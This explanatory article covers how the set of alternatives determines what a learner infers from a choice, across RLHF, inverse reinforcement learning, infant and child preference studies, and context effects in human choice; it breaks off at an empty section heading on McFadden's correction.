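# How the comparison set shapes the goal a learner infers

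## Why a choice reveals a goal only against alternatives

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do, say or pick. It produces a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number, with higher numbers for better ones. In chess, the reward is already defined as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Most tasks have no ready-made reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) contrast chess with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is far from obvious what the score should be. Researchers therefore infer the reward for such tasks from people.

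What a choice reveals about a person's goal depends on what else they could have done. Somebody who takes the stairs to the fifth floor may like exercise, or the lift may be out of order. Watching the climb more closely won't settle which, but finding out whether the lift works will help. The comparison set is the alternatives against which a learner (the program doing the inferring) judges an item that somebody chose or produced. The climb is some evidence that the person likes taking the stairs if that set contains a working lift, but no evidence if the stairs were the only way up.

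*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead takes a reward function as given and searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem as IRL since the 1970s, calling it discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at the same formula for choice probabilities. The largest published use of IRL they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. A trip is evidence about how a driver weighs hills only because the driver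 could have taken a flatter or steeper road.

Developers widely use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The record of that judgement, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a reward model on many such pairs to score any response, then use the scores to train the language model. A preference pair records the whole comparison set, which is the two responses, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) nobody records the set and the learner has to assume one.

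### The Boltzmann choice rule

Getting from a choice to a reward takes a model of how people choose. The standard one assumes that people tend to pick what is better for them and slip more often when the options are close. Write C for the set of options, c for the chosen one and r(c) for its reward. The Boltzmann choice rule gives the probability of the choice as

P(c | r, C) = exp(b·r(c)) / Σ exp(b·r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

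The numerator depends on the chosen option alone. The alternatives come in through the denominator and nowhere else.

The number b, which most papers write as β and call the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At b = 0, every option is equally likely, whatever its reward. If two options' rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time at b = 1 and 95 percent at b = 3. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule for a person who settles for a good enough option, while assuming as little else as possible about the person. The value of b is lower when the person is willing to settle for an option further below the best.

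Choices alone cannot determine b. Doubling every reward and halving b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choice data identify only the product of b and the rewards, as Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. Adding a constant to every reward also changes nothing, because the constant cancels between numerator and denominator, so a single reward value is meaningful only in comparison with another. Rawat and Rust give the matching result for behaviour that unfolds over time, where choice probabilities determine the differences in value between actions but not the overall level.

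For two options the rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model,

P(c₁ over c₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b·[r(c₁) − r(c₂)])),

where only the difference in reward appears. This is the form that RLHF normally uses. Developers usually hold b constant across annotators and questions, though Horter and colleagues lower it for judgements that look like the product of a cognitive bias.

Rodríguez, in *The Conditional Logit Model*, traces the exponential rule to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from the single requirement that the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is in the set. Pitis goes through the algebra. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the gap in their values. The gap between x and z is the sum of the gaps from x to y and from y to z, while the odds of x over z must equal the odds of x over y times the odds of y over z. If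 better options must also have better odds, only an exponential function turns these sums into products. The argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the gap would work, so for preference pairs the exponential is an assumption that the data format does not require.

Luce's requirement also fails in a well-known way. In Rodríguez's version, half of a town's commuters take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus, and the bus riders don't care about colour. The town then withdraws the blue bus. Its riders would presumably switch to the red bus, leaving commuters evenly split between train and bus. But the rule preserves the earlier two-to-one odds of train against red bus, so it predicts that two thirds of commuters will take the train. Pitis applies the problem to language models. If eleven responses are equally good and ten of them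 paraphrase one another, the rule gives about 91 percent of the probability to the ten paraphrases. So even the number of near-copies in a comparison set matters.

A learner uses the rule backwards, by way of Bayes' theorem. It begins with a prior probability P(r) for each candidate reward function and, after seeing a choice, updates to

P(r | c, C) ∝ P(c | r, C) · P(r).

The learner gives more weight to a candidate reward if the choice was more probable under it than under the other candidates. When several choices are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply.

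### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon and colleagues built a general scheme on this rule and named it reward-rational implicit choice. They treat almost anything a person does to or around a robot as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as choosing. The scheme needs two ingredients. One is the set. The other is a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour, since a reward function scores behaviour and can't score a sentence or a push directly. Three of their cases look like this (a trajectory is a complete course of behaviour from start to finish):

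| Feedback | Options in the set | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping on the spot for the rest of the run, or carrying on as planned |

The off switch is the clearest example of what the scheme adds. If the robot treats a press only as a command to stop, it learns nothing more from it. If it treats the press as a choice between two trajectories, the press is evidence that the rest of its plan was worse than standing still, and the robot can use that evidence the next day. Corrections can also be treated as choices. A person who pushes a robot arm aside has chosen one of many possible pushes, each of which corresponds to the robot's planned path bent smoothly to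 pass through a new point. The same applies to language. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving again, but a person who wanted that would have said so, so the comparison set should include the instruction they didn't give.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the effect of the comparison set with a small grid containing a rug and a goal square. The unknown reward depends on being on the rug, getting the rug dirty and reaching the goal. In their comparison, the person chooses between two paths to the goal, one across the rug and one round it. Choosing the path round the rug eliminates every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but it gives no information about whether the goal is worth reaching, because both paths reach it. A demonstration of a path to the goal does give that information, because some of the trajectories the person could have shown instead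 never reach the goal. Like the comparison, a correction gives no information about the goal, because every correction in the example changes the path but not where it ends.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this generality. Nobody observes an implicit set of options, so the learner may assume the wrong one and infer a worse reward. There may not even be a single correct set. A person who hits a robot's off switch has chosen that over doing nothing, but also over pushing the arm or shouting an instruction. Jeon and colleagues show that the robot can learn more from the same act by counting those among the options. Someone still has to specify the set of options before the scheme can infer anything from a choice.

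### Why features common to every option drop out

The part played by the alternatives is easiest to see when the reward is linear. Give each option a list of features f(c), and let the reward be a weighted sum of them, r(c) = w·f(c). Learning the goal then means learning the weights w. The logarithm of the Boltzmann rule is

log P(c | w, C) = b·w·f(c) − log Σ exp(b·w·f(c′)).

To see how a choice should move the weights, differentiate with respect to w. The left-hand term gives b·f(c). The logarithm of the sum gives b times the average of the features over the whole set, where each option counts in proportion to the probability that the current weights give it. Together:

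gradient = b · [ f(c) − Σ P(c′ | w, C)·f(c′) ].

The gradient is b times the difference between the chosen option's features and their expected values over the set. A learner that follows it raises the weight on a feature when the chosen option has more of that feature than expected under the current weights, and lowers the weight when the option has less. If every option has the same amount of a feature, the difference for that feature is zero whatever the weights are. The choice then can't show how much the person cares about the feature, even if they care about it more than anything else. Any definite weight the learner gives that feature must come from its prior or from some tendency of the training procedure.

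This result predates RLHF. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, surveyed two-option models in which the probability of a choice depends on weights applied to the difference between the options' features, so features with equal values cancel before estimation starts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses the same gradient for whole taxi routes, subtracting the features the model expects from the features of the observed routes.

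A feature shared by both responses cancels out of the comparison when reward is linear in the features, but it may not cancel otherwise. Suppose warmth improves an answer in proportion to the answer's length. Two equally warm answers of different lengths then differ in reward because of their warmth, so a choice between them is evidence about how warmth affects reward. Reward models for language are large neural networks that can represent such interactions, so a feature that is the same in both responses can still affect the update. Adding an equal amount of reward to both responses still has no effect on the probability of the choice.

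### One choice against four different sets

A small example shows how much the comparison set can change what a learner infers. Four answers to a question differ in correctness and politeness. Answer A is both correct and polite (1,1), B is only polite (0,1), C is only correct (1,0), and D is neither (0,0). Hypothesis 1 is that the person values only correctness, and hypothesis 2 is that they value only politeness. Each hypothesis starts at probability 0.5, and b is 1. The person always picks A.

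| Comparison set | Probability of choosing A under hypothesis 1 | Probability of choosing A under hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 1 after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.594 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.406 |
| A and D | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the choice is between A and B, hypothesis 1 gives them rewards of 1 and 0, so A is chosen with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731. Hypothesis 2 gives both answers a reward of 1, so A is chosen with probability 0.5. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of hypothesis 1 is then 0.731/(0.731 + 0.5) = 0.594. Replacing B with C reverses the result, and hypothesis 2 gets the 0.594. The chosen answer is the same in every row, but the learner moves towards correctness, towards politeness or not at all, depending on the alternative.

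Choosing A over D and choosing A when it is the only option both leave hypotheses 1 and 2 equally likely, but the learner still learns something from the choice over D. If we add a hypothesis 3, that the person cares about neither feature, and start all three at one third, choosing A over D lowers hypothesis 3 to about 0.25, because a person who cares about neither feature would pick D half the time. Choosing A when it is the only option leaves all three at one third. The gradient follows the same pattern. With both weights at zero, choosing A over B raises only the weight on correctness, while choosing A over D raises both weights equally, so the learner can tell that something about A was good but not which feature.

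One comparison is weak evidence even when B is exactly the right alternative. Five independent choices of A over B raise the probability of hypothesis 1 to 0.87. But even if the chooser is perfectly consistent (b is very large), a single choice can't raise it above two thirds, because somebody who cares only about politeness would still pick A half the time. Five clicks by a tired annotator who always takes the left-hand answer aren't independent, but the formula still multiplies them as if they were.

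Enlarging the set doesn't reliably help. If the person picks A from all four answers, hypothesis 1 returns to 0.5 because the effects of B and C cancel out. If the learner lists B a second time as a bus of another colour, a single choice of A raises hypothesis 1 to 0.63 instead of 0.594. The extra confidence comes entirely from the duplicate, since the person made the same choice.

### Four meanings of "baseline"

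"Baseline", meaning whatever a choice is compared with, can refer to four different things, only one of which is a fact about the person.

The choice set is the set of options the person could in fact have chosen. In the stairs example, it depends on whether the lift was working and whether the person knew that. The learner seldom sees this set directly, so it works with an assumed choice set, the options it believes the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because the shopper noticed only its flashy wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, bigger packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping and high prices. The same error occurs in the example with four answers when the person saw A and D but the learner assumed A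 and B, which raised the probability of hypothesis 1 to 0.594 without any evidence.

Negatives are the items that training data present as worse. Sometimes a person really did reject them, but often a procedure supplied them. Horter and colleagues did this deliberately. They took multiple-choice questions that tempt people into known reasoning errors and reduced each one to a pair, the correct answer and the answer that fits the error. For one of their two datasets, a language model selected the erroneous answer. To imitate biased annotators, they then marked the erroneous answer as preferred, by default three times as often as the correct one. The correct answer is therefore the negative in most pairs, although no person rejected it. This is a sensible way to test a remedy for bias, but the Bradley–Terry formula treats these pairs exactly as it treats human judgements, so a reward model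 trained on them will learn the preferences the procedure assigned as if a person had expressed them.

A reference point is a baseline for measurement that nobody chose or rejected. Choices reveal only differences in value, so an analyst who wants actual numbers has to fix one of them. Rodríguez sets the value of the last option to zero and measures the others from there. In IRL, the equivalent is an anchor action, whose reward the analyst takes as known in every situation. Rawat and Rust warn that if the anchor's value is wrong, the model can still fit the observed choices perfectly while its rewards are wrong, and its predictions may fail once circumstances change. In language model training, the equivalent is a reference model, the fixed starting model used to measure how far the new one has moved.

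## How people read, and are swayed by, the options not chosen

A robot needs someone to write down its comparison set, but people infer each other's goals without that help. Developmental psychologists have tried to find out how early in life people start to take the alternatives into account.

Infants can't report what they expect, so experimenters time how long they look, assuming that an unexpected event holds their attention for longer. Most of this work uses a design that Amanda Woodward published in 1998. An infant watches a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. The experimenter then swaps the toys' positions, and the hand reaches either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Infants look longer when the hand reaches for the other toy, even though it follows the same path as before. Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed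 Action*, review about twenty years of such research and take the result to mean that infants link the reach to a particular toy.

### One toy or two

Song, Baillargeon and Fisher (2014), in *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information*, ran the design with seven-month-olds, with and without a second toy. Sixteen infants watched a woman's arm reach four times for a toy egg that stood beside a toy tree. After the swap, they looked for an average of 24.2 seconds when she took the tree and 16.2 seconds when she took the egg. For another sixteen, the tree appeared only after the same four reaches. They looked for 19.8 seconds when she took the tree and 20.3 when she took the egg. Both groups saw the same test events, so the first group's result can't come from the tree being more interesting. It also can't come from a learned association between hand and egg, because the second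 group had as much chance to form one.

Hernik and Southgate (2012), in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, report that other laboratories found no expectation in infants from 3.5 to 12.5 months old after seeing an agent act on a lone object. The agents in those studies included a self-propelled box. What the agent can see also matters. Liu and Sun (2018), in *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, describe earlier work in which infants treated repeated grasping as a sign of preference only if the person could detect both objects. So infants seem to consider the options the agent knows about, rather than everything on the stage.

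Infants can also keep track of which object was rejected. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe an experiment in which nine-month-olds watched someone choose object A over B on some trials and B over C on others. The infants later looked longer at reaches that broke this pattern. Reaching for B broke the pattern when the alternative was A but not when it was C, so the infants must have remembered the alternatives as well as the chosen objects.

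### Why a lone reach produces no expectation

According to the commonly accepted explanation, which Luo and Baillargeon proposed in 2005, infants understand that the woman is trying to get the egg but have no evidence that she prefers it to a tree, since she may have taken it only because nothing else was there. Under the Boltzmann choice rule, too, choosing the only available option gives no evidence of a preference.

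Hernik and Southgate object that infants could then rarely use what they know about someone's goal, because new objects and people keep turning up. If A is chasing B and they run into a crowd, an observer should still expect A to chase B. But a single comparison may be enough to carry an expectation into a new situation. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020) showed 14-month-olds a hand that repeatedly chose one toy over another, such as a car over a telephone, and then replaced the telephone with a ball. The infants looked for 12.5 seconds when the hand took the ball and 8 when it took the car, even though they had to work out by elimination which half-hidden toy was the car. A Bayesian learner would also expect the hand to take the car. Choosing the car over the telephone raises the car's estimated value above whatever the learner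 assumes about an unfamiliar toy, while taking a car that stands alone doesn't.

Hernik and Southgate's own explanation is that infants never attribute a goal to the lone reach. They tested this by giving infants a different clue. Three groups of 16 nine-month-olds watched an animated red block approach a lone object. The block followed the same curved path in every group, but the wall in its way differed. A second object then appeared, and the block approached either the new object or the old one.

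| What the infants saw first | Seconds of looking, new object approached | Seconds of looking, old object approached | Infants who looked longer at the new object's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall that made the detour necessary | 10.76 | 7.38 | 12 of 16 |
| No wall | 5.10 | 5.99 | 7 of 16 |
| A wall too short to need such a detour | 7.55 | 9.72 | 8 of 16 |

Only the infants who saw a necessary detour expected the block to keep pursuing the old object, though they knew no more than the others about which of the two objects it preferred. The groups are small, but the result is direct evidence that nine-month-olds can attribute a goal, and carry it over to a new situation, without information about preference. Hernik and Southgate conclude that infants need some cue to the goal, such as the block taking an efficient route or passing over another object. They argue that a direct approach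 to a lone object provides neither cue.

The experiment gives weaker support to that last claim. With no wall, the block had a straight path to the object and didn't take it, which is odd if it wants to reach the object. A hand that goes straight to a lone egg isn't behaving oddly, so infants might attribute a goal to the hand even if they don't attribute one to the wandering block. In *Theories, evidence and intuitions about infants’ attributions of goals*, their reply to critics, Hernik and Southgate grant that adults would probably call the direct approach goal-directed, but they see no evidence that infants do. Two of the critics, Luo and Choi, suggest that infants see the block take the trouble to go round a wall and infer that it likes the object. Hernik and Southgate answer that the pointless detours were just as long and had no such effect.

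Another possibility is that infants attribute a goal but record it too loosely, as taking an object rather than taking that egg. Tatone, Hernik and Csibra (2021) tested this with 12-month-olds, again in groups of 16, in *Facilitation of object encoding in infants by the observation of giving*. After watching a person take a lone object, infants looked no longer when the person took a different object (11.73 seconds) than when the person took the same one (11.75). They looked longer when the person put the original object away (14.83 seconds) than when the person took it (8.27), although this difference was reliable only among infants who saw the changed action first. The infants had apparently understood the action without registering which object the person took.

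A person who finds only a toy dog on the table can hardly take the ball, so infants might have noticed the new object without finding anything strange. Tatone and colleagues' other experiment makes that less likely. When the person gave the lone object to someone, infants looked for 21.23 seconds if the object was different and 8.76 seconds if it was the same. Giving a different object is no stranger than taking one, yet here infants noticed the change. In Robson and Kuhlmeier's version of this explanation, a second object helps infants remember the first. They cite a study in which the presence of a second object, whatever it was, prompted nine-month-olds to encode the target.

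Because all of these explanations predict equal looking times after a lone reach, equal looking doesn't show that a seven-month-old weighs evidence as a Bayesian learner would. Studies also don't always find equal looking. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues' 14-month-olds who had seen a lone object looked longer when the hand later chose that same object (15.4 seconds) than when it chose the new one (6.6 seconds). The researchers suggest, after the fact, that the infants expected something to happen to the new toy because it had just come out of hiding. Results also depend on the measure. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019), a replication across several laboratories, measured where infants look before an action is complete and found that they anticipate the path of the movement, not its goal.

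### Five red discs from three boxes

Older children can say what they think somebody likes. Kushnir, Xu and Wellman showed three- and four-year-olds a squirrel puppet who looked into a box of toys and picked out five red discs. Depending on the child, discs made up all, half or 18 percent of the toys in the box, and any others were blue plastic flowers. The experimenter then set out a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder and asked the child for the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys the second time, so a child who guessed would choose the kind of toy Squirrel had picked an average of 0.67 times out of 2.

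*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared the children's answers with the mixed multinomial logit, a model economists use to predict what people will buy. The model applies the Boltzmann choice rule to a reward that is linear in the features. Choices look partly random because some features are visible only to the chooser. The learner's prior over the values of the visible features is a normal distribution. Its spread is the model's only free parameter and has little influence on the fit.

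A simplified calculation shows why the box matters. Suppose b is 1, and Squirrel either doesn't care which toy he gets or gets 2 more units of reward from a disc than from a flower. We count each toy in the box as a separate option and ignore that the box empties slightly as he picks.

| Discs in the box | Times children picked the disc, out of 2 | How many times more probable five discs are if Squirrel likes discs |
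|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.96 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 17 |
| 18% | 1.67 | about 480 |

Squirrel takes five discs in all three conditions, but the evidence that he likes discs ranges from none to very strong, depending on how many of the toys in the box are flowers. The number of flowers is relevant because a puppet who grabbed toys at random would rarely get five discs from a box that is mostly flowers. In the earlier example, listing a duplicate bus gave the learner unjustified confidence.

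The model fits the children's answers closely except when the box holds only discs. Squirrel's picks are then uninformative, yet children chose the disc somewhat more often than they would by guessing, though the difference wasn't statistically significant and may be noise. Lucas and colleagues also offer the explanation that Squirrel didn't have to take anything. They added one unobserved option to each choice, with features unlike any toy's, to represent whatever else he could have done. Picking a disc over that option counts as some evidence of liking discs, and adding it moved the model's predictions closer to the children's answers. One test of this explanation would be to tell children that Squirrel has to take something, which should make their preference for the disc disappear.

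The same reasoning complicates the infant results. A woman who reaches four times for a lone egg could have kept her hand still. If infants counted that as an option, they should expect her to like the egg at least a little, and look longer when she takes the tree. The seven-month-olds in Song and colleagues' study did not look longer. Either infants of that age do not count doing nothing as an option, or something other than weighing options explains their behaviour.

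Lucas and colleagues apply the model to a change that Repacholi and Gopnik found between 14 and 18 months. An adult tasted raw broccoli with pleasure and crackers with disgust, then held out a hand and asked for some. The younger children mostly offered the crackers they liked themselves, and only 12.5 percent of their offers were broccoli, against 69 percent of the older children's. Lucas and colleagues argue that the younger children's behaviour may be a rational response to limited evidence. A child who has seen few choices, mostly by relatives with similar tastes, can explain them by assuming that everyone likes the same things. The child needs many more observations before different tastes for different people become the better explanation. By 13 months, infants in Liu and Sun's experiments expected an actor who preferred one object to prefer an object of the same shape in another colour,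 but they didn't extend the preference to a second actor. The actors said aloud which object they liked, which may have made the task easier.

### How adults weigh what someone gave up

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether adults infer preferences from choices by working backwards through a model of how people choose. In the first experiment, participants ranked 47 of other people's choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. The model's predictions agreed well with the rankings.

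Someone who gives up a bag with a mint, a fudge and a liquorice for a single toffee must like toffee a good deal, provided the other sweets are worth having. Someone who takes a bag with all four sweets over an empty one may have wanted any of them. Both people end up with a toffee, but the first choice is much better evidence of liking toffee because that person gave up more and got nothing else.

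In their second experiment, Jern and colleagues repeated and extended a 1974 study by Newtson, in which people saw pairs of choices and judged which was better evidence of a preference. The model again predicted the results, including a previously unexplained effect of the order of the choices. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) uses the same kind of inference to predict whom adults will copy. Participants could infer other people's preferences from their behaviour and use them to decide whom to learn from. This matters when the best-informed person has different preferences from the learner, as when a vegan is ordering in a restaurant and the best-informed diner is a committed meat-eater.

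### When the options change the choice

The alternatives can affect what the chooser picks as well as what an observer concludes. The Boltzmann rule allows for only a limited effect on the choice. It fixes each option's reward, so adding an option can only lower the probability of the existing ones.

Adding a poor option can make a similar but better one more popular, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offered people either $6 or an elegant pen, and 36 percent took the pen. When they added a second, clearly inferior pen, only 2 percent chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46 percent. A learner that fits the Boltzmann rule to each set, with b at 1, would infer that the elegant pen's value is 0.58 below the money's from the first set and only 0.12 below it from the second, although the pen and the money are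 the same in both.

The attraction effect is less reliable than its fame suggests. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies and found it mainly when they described the options by numbers, such as a price and a quality score. It largely disappeared when people could see or taste what they were choosing. Huber, Payne and Puto, who first reported the effect in 1982, replied that it appears only if people notice that the added option is inferior and don't already have a firm preference. Both conditions are plausible, and if they hold, a learner can't correct for the effect just by knowing which options were on offer.

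In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it falls between two others. Simonson and Tversky asked people to choose between two Minolta cameras, one at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and the participants split evenly. Other participants could also choose a third camera at about $470. Of these, 57 percent chose the middle camera, 22 percent the cheapest and 21 percent the most expensive. The odds between the two cheaper cameras moved to more than five to two in favor of the middle one, when under Luce's requirement they would have stayed even. The middle camera's share rose even though one might expect the most expensive camera to draw most of its buyers from the middle one, its closer substitute.

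Preferences can reverse between joint evaluation, where a person sees the options side by side, and separate evaluation, where each person sees only one. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked people what they would pay for sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus 16 more, nine of them broken, which left seven extra usable pieces. People who saw both sets offered about $32 for the larger and $30 for the smaller. People who saw only one offered about $23 for the larger and $33 for the smaller. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's studies and described their replication as mostly successful.

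Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot, but anyone can see that broken crockery is bad. Seeing both sets makes the count easy to judge, and the broken pieces matter less. A learner that collected a price for each set separately would rank the two sets in the opposite order from one that collected comparisons. The comparison is the better guide here, since nobody is worse off with seven extra intact pieces. Comparisons aren't always better, because seeing two things together can also draw attention to a difference that the person would never notice when using either one.

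## How inverse reinforcement learning scores behaviour against alternatives

The people in these experiments chose among a few options in front of them. IRL usually starts from behaviour that takes many steps, such as a drive across a city, and the alternatives are all the other ways the drive could have gone. Each IRL method has its own rule for supplying these alternatives.

A commuter with three routes to work takes the motorway on 600 of 1,000 trips, the ring road on 300 and a back road on 100. The learner's conclusions from this record depend a good deal on the method.

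### Matching or beating every other policy

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* works out which rewards would make the demonstrated policy optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the condition, which in slightly rearranged form is

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each situation. P* contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another under the demonstrated policy, and Pₐ contains the same probabilities for taking action a. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP*)⁻¹R is the expected total reward from each situation onwards. The condition therefore compares following the demonstration with departing from it for one step and then returning. If no such departure gives a higher expected total, the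 demonstrated policy does at least as well as every other policy.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets the condition, because every policy is then optimal. Requiring the demonstrated policy to be the only optimal one doesn't help much. Vaidyanath explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this excludes zero itself but still admits rewards arbitrarily close to it. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward that maximises the total gap between the demonstrated action and the next best one, so only the closest rival in each situation affects the score. When the learner has sample trajectories but no full policy, their method builds up the set of rivals step by step. The learner starts with a random policy, finds a reward under which the demonstrator beats it, computes the best policy for that reward, adds this policy to the rivals and repeats.

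If the learner assumes that the commuter is strictly optimal, it must infer that all three routes are equally good, because the commuter uses all of them, even though the record shows a clear favourite. Ziebart and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that require the demonstration to outscore the alternatives by a margin. Often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else, because people make mistakes and the learner's features omit things they care about.

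### Every trajectory in the sum

Maximum entropy IRL drops the requirement that the demonstration must win. It applies the Boltzmann choice rule to whole trajectories:

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ exp(r(τ′)), with the sum running over every possible trajectory τ′.

Ziebart and colleagues derive this by choosing among the many probability distributions over paths that have the same average features as the demonstrations. They choose the one with the highest entropy, which favours no path more than the features require. If each of the commuter's routes has its own reward and the back road's is zero, the fitted rewards are ln 6 = 1.79 for the motorway and ln 3 = 1.10 for the ring road, so the learner now recovers the commuter's ranking.

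The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so a program can't list them all. It works backwards from the destination. At each junction it adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue, reusing the totals from junctions closer to the destination. A forward pass then gives the expected number of visits to each stretch of road, which is enough to compute the gradient.

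Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to about 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Even with the efficient algorithm, they compared each route only with those in "a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths", to save time and limit routes that go round in circles. On trips held back for testing, the route the model gave the highest probability shared 78.8 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route. A margin method reached 75.3 percent, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4 percent.

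Ziebart and colleagues also compared their model with one that applies the exponential rule separately at each junction. Suppose that three equally good paths lead from A to B, and that two of them share their first turn. The junction model splits the traffic evenly at the first turn, so it gives the lone path 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Maximum entropy IRL gives each path a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider the uneven split a defect, because paths with equal rewards should be equally likely. That is right if drivers see three distinct paths. But if the two paths that share a turn differ only by one side street, they are near-duplicates, like the red bus and the blue bus, and the uneven split may be closer to what drivers do.

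A study of where households in Washington, D.C., chose to live gives some evidence on how people count near-copies. McFadden's *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* discusses a coefficient that would be 1 if every home in a census tract counted as a separate option and 0 if the whole tract counted as one. Lerman estimated it at 0.49 (standard error 0.09). At that value, doubling the number of similar homes in a tract would multiply the tract's odds of being chosen by about 1.4, rather than doubling them or leaving them unchanged. An IRL method that counts every path as a separate option assumes a coefficient of 1.

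The 2008 method has another problem when outcomes are uncertain. Rawat and Rust explain that it counts the randomness of the world along with the randomness of the driver's choices, which biases it towards risk-seeking behaviour. For example, a trip on which every traffic light happens to be green is a possible trajectory, but no driver can choose it. A 2010 version, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the choices. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome.

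### Weighting the alternatives by a baseline policy

Maximum entropy IRL starts by treating all trajectories alike. In 2011 Boularias, Kober and Peters proposed relative entropy IRL, which starts from a baseline policy that makes some trajectories more likely than others. If the baseline produces trajectory τ with probability Q(τ), the model becomes

P(τ) = Q(τ)·exp(r(τ)) / Σ Q(τ′)·exp(r(τ′)).

The learner now uses reward to explain only what the baseline doesn't. Each route's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the commuter takes it to how often the baseline does, again measured relative to the back road.

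| Baseline's use of motorway, ring road and back road | Reward of motorway | Reward of ring road | Reward of back road |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | −0.29 | 1.10 | 0 |

The trips are the same in every row, but the motorway goes from the best route to the worst. Whether the last row is sensible depends on what the baseline represents. If 80 percent is how often a navigation app sends people down the motorway regardless of what they want, then a commuter who takes it only 60 percent of the time is avoiding it. If the baseline comes from other commuters who also want to get to work quickly, dividing by it removes the goal the learner is trying to infer.

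The learner can also estimate the sum by reweighting trajectories from any known policy. It doesn't need to know the probabilities with which the world responds to each action, because they are the same under the baseline and the sampling policy and so cancel out.

### Sampling from a policy that keeps changing

Sampling from a fixed policy works badly when good behaviour is rare. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pour a glass of water, so the learner will find out little by comparing a demonstration with its samples. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, improves the sampling policy as the reward improves. In Rawat and Rust's description, a neural network represents the reward, the policy trains on the current reward for only a few iterations, and its new trajectories become the alternatives for the next reward update. As training goes on,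 the learner compares the demonstrations with better alternatives.

A policy optimised for reward produces high-reward trajectories more often than uniform sampling would. Guided cost learning corrects for this by dividing each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability q(τ) that the policy would produce it. The learner also adds demonstrations to the samples, so the sum includes good behaviour that the policy can't yet produce.

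Generative adversarial imitation learning compares the expert with a changing policy more directly. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, while the policy learns to make the two indistinguishable. For each action in each situation, the best possible discriminator gives the value d_E / (d_E + d_π), where d_E and d_π are how often the expert and the policy take that action in that situation. The discriminator therefore measures how the expert differs from the current policy. Once the policy matches the expert, the value is one half everywhere, and a reward computed from it is constant even though the expert's goal hasn't changed.

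### McFadden's correction for sampled alternatives

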